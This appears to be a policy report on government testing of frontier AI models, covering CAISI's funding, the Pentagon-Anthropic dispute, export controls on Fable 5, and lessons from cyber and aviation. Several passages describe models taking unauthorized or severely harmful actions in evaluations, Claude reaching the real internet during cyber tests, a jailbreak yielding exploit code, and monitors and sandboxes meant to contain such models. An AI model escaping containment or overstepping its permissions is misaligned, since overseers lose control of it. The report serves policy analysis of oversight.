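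UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. By these figures, it spends less than twice as much per employee, so most of the spending gap comes from its larger staff. CAISI's small staff has to test American models before launch, assess Chinese ones and write guidance, among other work. It would find it much harder to spare people for a project like the Zero Energy cyber range, which took the British team five months to build.

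The center does have strong specialists. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on aligning language models.

### What a founding law would change

Congress funds CAISI but has never passed a law establishing it or defining its duties. The commerce secretary was therefore able to change its name and mission by announcement in 2025, and a future secretary could close it in much the same way. No law requires the center to publish its evaluations, or requires federal agencies or AI companies to act on its findings.

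The main bill to change this is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would write the center into law, provide $20 million a year, and order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority.

Obernolte thinks the center will need closer to $100 million, which would put its funding slightly ahead of UK AISI's. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know the exact need. Transformer's sources also cite a House rule that prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Funding has bipartisan support, and Kratsios told Obernolte that the center could use more.

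A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize the full $100 million. The center would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft stalled because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws.

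In September Obernolte and nine other members from both parties asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House then left for a recess that ran through the November elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Bills lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters then have to reintroduce them.

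H.R. 9363 would make the center harder to abolish, which might help it attract staff who want job security. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects it would let the center do much the same work as now, somewhat better and in greater quantity. A law that simply established the center would not have kept Burns in his job or the reports on the website. Congress would also have to limit the reasons for removing a director or require the center to publish summaries of its tests, perhaps with an exception for classified details.

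### What continued

The Journal reported in June that the center was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. In July, two people familiar with its work told Transformer that testing and research were continuing as before. Reuters reported in October that the center had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

The center's joint work also continued. It had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and reports in July still described all three as partners, even though White House officials had the center take down the announcement. In October the center published the incident practices with the NSA and CISA, and Scale AI, a partner, published its DualChem results. The center had stopped publishing its own model evaluations, but the Associated Press went too far when it wrote that the center had stopped publishing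 its research.

The evidence that testing continued is weaker for the autumn than for the summer. The figure of more than 40 evaluations dates from May, and the center has not published a newer one. Testing also doesn't mean that officials use the results. In June, the Commerce Department, which the center is part of, restricted Anthropic models. The center seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the department's decision.

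Transformer also compared the safety reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The center may have had too few people to look as hard, or it may have concentrated on capabilities instead of safeguards. It may also have found weaknesses that the government or the companies kept secret. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation, since only a year earlier the center's staff had found the flaws that let an attacker take over ChatGPT Agent.

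## What happens when a government and a company fall out, or access is withheld?

In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how the military may use Claude. Anthropic, one of the labs CAISI tests, was suing the department while CAISI was losing its directors. Safety testing seems to have continued during the dispute. Testers lost more that year when a lab withheld a model from Britain and paused outside tests after an accident.

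### The limits on military use

Anthropic refused to give the government a version of Claude without its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the company insisted on keeping these limits in its contracts and spoke publicly about its concerns.

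The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarizes the evidence the Pentagon gave in court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, though Anthropic later resolved the refusals. Anthropic had also objected that a possible military operation would violate Claude's terms of use.

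Each side has a point. A commander can't rely on a tool whose maker may object to the mission, and a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers wrong. Buyers and sellers who disagree this way usually stop doing business, and the Pentagon could have bought another model. Instead, on 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two procurement laws to bar Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain. Contractors that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon may therefore have to remove it.

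### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
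| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The two laws' different wording explains much of the split. The D.C. judges read FASCSA as covering a supplier that might limit what the military can do, whatever its intentions. They did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malice too.

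The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The California court found that the government was unconstitutionally punishing Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. The D.C. Circuit found no connection between the order and the company's public advocacy, and attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The court also held that the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure before issuing the order, but called the error harmless.

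Part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of Claude at issue, after delivery. But the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every lab trains its models and most update them, so the finding depends heavily on the other evidence, especially Claude's refusals and Anthropic's objection to the operation.

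Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to decline, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

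For now, Pentagon contractors have to treat the FASCSA order as active. According to Mondaq, however, they only have to remove Claude, or certify that they don't use it, if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### What happened to the safety work

CAISI kept working with Anthropic after the designation, which came from a different department. Their renegotiated partnership was still in place in May, two months after Hegseth's order. Anthropic says the US government and UK AISI helped red-team its Fable 5 model in the weeks before its launch on 9 June. Later that month CAISI tested the model's safeguards again, before and after a repair.

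It is harder to tell what happened to the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration. That agency is part of the Department of Energy, so an order about Pentagon contracts would not by itself have ended the cooperation. But this kind of classifier needs new indicators and checks from time to time, and neither side has publicly confirmed that these continued after March.

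The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities related to Anthropic. This could complicate the government's own testing, because the department takes part in CAISI's interagency testing group and the NSA, which is part of the department, helps lead the cyber review of new models. Officials may see a clear line between buying a model and examining one, but they have not publicly explained where they draw it.

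| Channel | What stopped | What continued | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Nothing known | The renegotiated agreement, and tests of Fable 5's safeguards | Whether Pentagon specialists still help to test Claude |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nothing known | Nothing confirmed since March | Whether the nuclear agency still checks the classifier |
| Military and classified use | Use of Claude in contracts where the Pentagon enforces its order | Other contractors' use, unless they get a written instruction | Whether the department met its September deadline, and what the intelligence agencies did |
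| Other agencies' access to Claude | Whatever they cut before the August injunction | The injunction blocks the broader designation and related agency actions | How many agencies went back to using Claude |

No published account identifies a safety study that the dispute canceled or delayed. The clearest documented harm to safety work is indirect. CAISI lost Collin Burns as director, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic.

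The ruling could also do damage over time. The Pentagon used Claude's refusals as evidence against Anthropic, although a model that refuses a request may be working as its safety training intended. A lab that wants military contracts now has a reason to train the government's version to refuse less, or to report its refusals less openly. Nobody has shown that a lab has done either.

### The recall of Fable 5

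The Commerce Department started a separate conflict with Anthropic on 12 June, when it put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

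The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company later tested other models, including several weaker ones, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

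If that is right, the Amazon method gave attackers almost nothing new, and recalling the model did little to improve security. But the comparison comes from the company that wanted to resume selling the model, and the government has not published its own technical case.

The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic proposes scoring each one on four criteria:

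- how much it adds to what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion. If a scale like this had been agreed beforehand, officials could have asked for a repair within a set number of days and kept a recall for something worse. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, but it would restrain the government only if the government adopted it too.

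Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own assessment. On 26 June the government let a limited group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

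Defenders lost a useful tool during the suspension. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, and some were using it to find flaws in their own systems. The ban on foreign nationals would also have covered most of UK AISI's staff, unless they had an exemption. The institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so any interruption was short.

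The episode ended with Anthropic promising the American government more cooperation. It committed to expanding early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, with its own engineers working alongside government testers. It also offered computing power for joint research and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. These measures would improve testing, but Anthropic announced them on the day the controls were lifted, so it is hard to know how freely it offered them.

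### Britain waits for Mythos 5.1

Access became less certain outside the United States. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The newspaper also found that comparable American organizations did get access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's April 2024 report that most leading labs had not yet given the institute early access. Earlier, in August 2025, about 60 British members of Parliament accused Google of breaking its safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments and that outside testers,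 including the institute, had examined the model.

Mythos 5.1 was a more worrying case because AISI had a particular reason to test it. In July, the previous version, Mythos 5, had been responsible for most of the unauthorized actions in AISI's own evaluation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict real-world behavior. AISI was unusually well placed to check the claimed improvement because it had recorded the original behavior, but it could not do so while Anthropic was still able to delay the launch.

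Anthropic did not explain its decision, saying only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected the US administration had asked the company to leave the institute out, but this was unconfirmed, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic.

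Security is another possible explanation. Anthropic was tightening its rules for outside testers that August, and one of its two sets of incidents had happened at AISI. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also misbehaved in that evaluation, though much less, and OpenAI still gave AISI its Astra model before release.

The suspicion of American pressure became more plausible later in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly counted Anthropic's new model as the second it had kept from the institute in a month. Such a request would delay British testing but not necessarily end it. If the American review ran up to the launch date, though, Britain would get the model too late to influence the release.

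The request does not seem to have ended Britain's access altogether, since the institute was reportedly testing Gemini 4 Argon in October and later published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. But neither Anthropic nor the institute has said whether the institute eventually received Mythos 5.1.

### Europe gets the older model

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, about three months after its release and just after Mythos 5.1 replaced it as Anthropic's strongest cyber model. Access to the older model still helps the agency anticipate what attackers may soon be able to do, since other developers tend to catch up, but it doesn't show the newest model's capabilities.

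The European Commission objected to the American export controls in June, saying that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The EU's own legal powers may be of limited use, because the AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organizations. A lab that doesn't release its most dangerous model in Europe may therefore also avoid having European inspectors examine it.

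### A pause for safety

Anthropic itself decided to pause outside testing that summer. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations for cases where Claude had reached the internet. It found suspicious cases within hours and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The company's own tests resumed fairly soon. Reuters reported that outside cyber tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks". They had resumed by 31 August, so the pause lasted at most 39 days.

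Stopping was reasonable. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, which failed in the incidents. It now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several more layers. By default, testers run the model in a hardened environment with no internet, and they check the connection before each evaluation. They also have the model try to break out under close supervision, confirm that the task can be solved, and use a monitor that alerts a human and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

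One rule is that testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, Claude had been told, falsely, that it had no internet access, and it often mistook real computers for part of the exercise.

Anthropic has not published a list of the tests that the pause delayed or canceled. It released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the day after the pause began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model already contained a set of pre-release evaluations, so the pause probably came too late to affect most of them.

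Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a greater concern. Anthropic released them on 1 September, one day after announcing that outside tests had resumed, and described their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. The pause could have covered as many as 39 of the 40 days before the launch, though it may have covered far fewer. The American organizations with early access may also have tested the model thoroughly. METR examined it too, but the finding Anthropic highlights from that work is about automating AI research and provides little information about hacking.

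Outsiders can't tell whether the company's most capable hacking model got a normal amount of independent cyber testing. A short statement in the safety report could have settled this by listing the outside cyber testers, how many days each had, and any planned tests they missed.

### Which breaks could a better agreement prevent?

Commercial timing is the easiest cause to deal with. A lab under pressure to launch may hand over a model late, or publish its safety report after the launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agreement could guarantee testers a minimum number of days with a near-final version and require the lab to delay the launch if it delivers late. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind has no such term, so the company could deliver a model on launch day without breaking the agreement.

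Labs will sometimes need to pause outside testing for security reasons. An agreement should allow these pauses, but it could also limit how much testing is lost. Suppose a lab stops outside tests three weeks before a planned launch because a model has escaped from its test environment. The agreement could require the lab to tell every affected tester which evaluations have stopped, and then either make up the lost testing days before release or publish what went untested. Agreeing on containment rules in advance should also make such pauses rarer and shorter.

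The government that makes the rules should resolve legal doubt about them. The June controls left Anthropic to work out immediately who could lawfully use its models, and a contract with a foreign institute could not have overridden those controls. The Commerce Department could issue a standing license that lets named allied institutes test restricted models under agreed security conditions, so that a lab's lawyers would know before the next emergency whether those institutes could have access.

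Political conflict is the hardest cause of a breakdown to remove, but keeping testing separate from government purchasing helps. CAISI could keep working with Anthropic partly because their agreement did not depend on the Pentagon wanting to use Claude. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind lacks that protection because it also covers schools and public services, and a dispute over either could spread to testing.

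If the White House did ask labs to keep new models from Britain, better terms between the British government and the labs would not have secured access. An American company has little reason to defy its own government for a foreign testing institute. The two governments would have to agree that both countries' institutes may test a model before its release.

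## What do cybersecurity and aviation show about information sharing that stops?

Governments have tested frontier models for only about three years, which is too little time to show what a long break in cooperation does to safety. Cybersecurity and aviation have longer records. Since 2015, American companies have exchanged information about hacking under a dedicated law, which lapsed twice between September 2025 and February 2026. Pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of cooperation that became too close.

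### The law that lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government and with each other. Sharing is voluntary, and companies have to remove personal information first. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) list the main protections they get in return:

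- The act shields them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules.
- Competitors can exchange threat data without breaking antitrust law.
- Nobody can obtain the shared information through a public records request.
- A company that shares a document with the government keeps its attorney-client privilege.

The act expired on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Sharing remained legal, as Inside Privacy (2025) explained, but companies could no longer rely on the protections. Congress restored the act on 12 November, 43 days later. It lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026, until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February. The extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, which helped companies that had kept sharing, but their lawyers could not have counted on that at the time.

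In September 2026 Congress extended the act again, to 11 December. A long renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants the renewal to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

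The House's version of the annual defense bill would extend the act through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate leaders took the first procedural step toward a package that would fund the government and might include the defense bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). They were still negotiating the text, so a third lapse was possible within days.

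### Predicted losses and observed ones

A former Defense Department adviser quoted by Baker McKenzie (2025) expected the first lapse to make information sharing "almost cease to exist overnight". A legislative staffer cited by CNAS (2026) guessed that it would reduce the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent.

About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). He gave no figures. He wanted Congress to renew the act, so he had a reason to mention any damage he had seen, though he also credited his own agency's reputation for keeping sharing steady. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change",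 but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining.

One account from the time of the lapse is far more alarming. In CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025), Michael Centrella, head of public policy at a security company, wrote that the number of threat indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. He attributed the figure to preliminary data from unnamed industry groups and federal partners.

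Centrella's figure could be right and still tell us little about how most companies reacted. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, counts what passed through the government's automated sharing system in earlier years:

| Year | Indicators shared | Participating organizations |
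|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Even with the act in force, the volume of shared indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns, as The Record reported. Volume recovered in 2024 mainly because one company joined and shared more than 8 million indicators. If that company had stopped sharing in October 2025, the total could have dropped by more than three-quarters even if everyone else had continued as before.

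Counting indicators also gives a million routine web addresses far more weight than one early warning about a new kind of attack. The legal protection lapsed on the day the government shutdown began, so it would be hard to separate the effect of losing that protection from the effect of absent government staff.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the prediction of a collapse, but it can't rule out a moderate loss. Any harm may have fallen on small organizations, which barely affect the totals. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* quotes a former FBI official who says that small hospitals and companies benefit most from sharing because they can't afford every security product. They mostly receive warnings rather than send them, so a count of what others send would not show whether they had become less safe.

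Daniel noticed a clearer decline that was unrelated to the act. CISA was sending fewer alerts, and NIST had stopped adding context to many of the software flaws it catalogs. He blamed cuts to staff and funding.

The next lapse could do more damage to AI security than the first two, which happened before the government created Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software flaws. Industry associations told House leaders in July 2026 that Gold Eagle depended on the act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

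The act also doesn't mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add threats such as *distillation attacks*, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Until then, a lab's lawyers have to judge whether a warning about such an attack qualifies for protection.

### The council that protected meetings

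Separately from the 2015 act, which protects the exchange of data, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council protected conversations. It let companies that run power grids, water systems and other essential services discuss their weaknesses with officials as a group, without the public meetings that federal law normally requires of advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025.

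Scott Algeier, who runs the technology industry's threat-sharing center and took part in the work, told Congress in April 2026 that "most of the work with CISA is at a standstill" because the legal framework for it was gone (Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026)). He was lobbying for a replacement, and another government shutdown was hampering the agency at the time. But his claim is plausible, since executives may refuse to discuss a weakness in a meeting that has lost its legal protection, even though computers can keep forwarding web addresses under an old agreement.

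The old council's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, appeared about 16 months after the abolition. It has four types of councils and an initial term of two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). In February, companies still had no confirmation that it would give them the same legal protection as the old council (FDD, 2026). Companies can also meet without the government, and nearly 50 from six sectors now belong to the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (T&D World, *Cross-Industry Response*). Members of such a group can compare experiences, but they have no intelligence agency to tell them who is behind an attack.

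### The investigation that ended early

The Cyber Safety Review Board studied major hacks roughly the way accident investigators study plane crashes. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. Its members were officials and private security experts. It could not compel testimony, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Even so, in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service, and called the company's security culture inadequate.

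On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. It never published its findings, and the department did not appoint a new board that year.

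The response to the hackers continued. Wiley Rein credits cooperation between the FBI and private companies with containing them inside the United States and getting information to 80 other countries. In August 2025, American and allied agencies published technical advice on how to find the intruders. But there was no longer an independent inquiry into why the companies and the government had failed to stop them. Nobody knows what it would have found, but the Microsoft report suggests it might have identified mistakes the companies had little reason to publicize.

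### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they were cleared to fly. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a program in 1975 to collect such warnings. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead, because NASA knew about aircraft but had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and the FAA still pays for most of it.

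Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants write to NASA about things that went wrong. NASA's analysts read each report, call the writer if they need more detail, and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. They then remove anything that could identify the writer and add many of the reports to a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it normally won't fine or suspend someone who sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

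NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. The reports are especially useful for studying human error. An early NASA study by Billings and Cheaney (1981) found that more than 70% of the reports involved a problem in passing on information, mostly by voice. Such reports can't show how often an error actually happens, because some people report more readily than others.

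Safety reports also help only if someone acts on them. In November 2018, after the first crash of a 737 MAX, American pilots told NASA about unexpected nose-down movements in the same model. Those incidents probably had a different cause from the crash, but one captain complained that the flight manual was badly inadequate. The MAX kept flying until a second one crashed four months later.

### How the 737 MAX passed its checks

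The two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. In its final report, published in September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

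The report describes how information failed to reach the regulator. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. It did not tell the FAA that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about problems but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor on other safety questions.

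The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS when it certified the plane. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not know this. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf.

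### How far the comparison holds

Boeing and AI labs are most alike in that each holds most of the evidence about its own product. The FAA had far stronger legal powers than CAISI and still missed a simulator result that Boeing kept to itself. A government institute that tests a model for a week is less able to notice what a lab leaves out. Better access would help, and so would a legal duty to disclose adverse results, because testers can't request a result they don't know exists. None of this shows that labs are hiding such results.

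NASA's role is a useful precedent for the voluntary reports of AI incidents that CAISI and the NSA began requesting in October. CAISI is not a regulator, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted two of Anthropic's models in June after learning of a jailbreak. A lab might hesitate to report a near-miss to that department, just as a pilot might hesitate to report one to a regulator that can impose penalties.

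However, confidentiality would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation, where removing a name from one of 100,000 reports hides the pilot well. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a detailed account of an escaped agent may identify the company even without its name. Reports from individual employees would be somewhat easier to disguise. The small number of labs also makes any sharing system fragile, as the automated cyber system was when a single contributor supplied most of its data.

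Aviation and AI also differ in how useful their safety reports are to attackers. A pilot's account of a confusing runway sign helps other pilots and is of little use to a criminal, so NASA can publish it. A working jailbreak helps attackers, so cybersecurity is the better model for sharing it. But an account of an AI agent that misread its instructions could often go into a public database like NASA's.

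AI models also change faster than aircraft. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX and kept it grounded in the United States for 20 months after the second crash. Labs replace their best models within months, so a finding about one model can be out of date before an investigation ends. Findings about people and procedures last longer. Billings and Cheaney's point about poor communication applied to many kinds of aircraft, and a rule about checking a test environment's internet connection applies to many models.

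Aviation also had standards that investigators could use to judge Boeing's decisions. Engineers had to classify how dangerous each failure would be and show that the worst ones were extremely unlikely. When the assumption about pilots' reactions proved wrong, investigators could trace how it had led to the wrong classification. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. If a tested model later contributed to a disaster, investigators might learn exactly what the lab and the government had known but still have no common standard for judging whether the lab should have released it.

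## What does safety research lose, and what can replace it?

If the US government and the labs stopped working together completely, some of the damage would be obvious at once, but some might stay hidden for years. No country has yet had a complete break, and CAISI has apparently kept testing in private. The evidence therefore comes from partial breaks, such as a withheld model or a halt in publication, and any claim about the effects of a complete break is a prediction.

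### Losses that would show slowly

Tests that need classified knowledge would probably get worse without anyone noticing if governments stopped helping. Anthropic's nuclear classifier depends on a list of warning signs from the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose specialists also checked its labels. Without that help, the classifier would still flag the kinds of conversation it already recognized, but it would miss whatever the specialists would have added later, and those misses would trigger no alert. Nobody has documented a filter that got worse after a government withdrew its help, so this loss remains a prediction, and it could take years to show.

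Governments could also lose their trained evaluators. Evaluators get better by working on models that few people have seen, and without that access they have less reason to stay in a lower-paid public job. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, but there is no public evidence that its other specialists left, so this too is mostly a prediction. Evaluators could resign within months, and rebuilding a team would take much longer.

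Safety research can easily lose comparable results, because small differences in method can change a score substantially. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each independent try. A lab that allows one try will report about 20%, while a lab that counts a success if any of five tries works will report about 67% (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). An institute that tests both labs' models in the same way removes that difference. To compare models across years, it also has to run older models on newer tests, which becomes impossible once a lab retires the old model.

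This loss has partly happened. CAISI stopped publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models in July 2026, and their absence is noticeable whenever a new generation of models comes out. Private groups can fill some of this gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a single exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies would go rogue.

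### Losses that have already begun

Governments have already missed chances for early warning. UK AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release to approved partners, and officials would have known that day that they had no results of their own. A missed test can leave two governments uninformed if the first would have shared its results with the second. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2024 UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed the results to its American counterpart. No published account links an attack to a missed test, so harm to the public is still a prediction.

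Without their own tests, officials have to rely more on what labs publish, which can understate what is happening inside the labs. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

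Candid reports of failures depend on whether employees feel safe making them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Both believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account.

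Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals. But whatever the reason for them, it could take only days for fear to change what employees tell evaluators. It would then be hard to tell from outside whether a lab had fewer problems or its staff had stopped reporting them.

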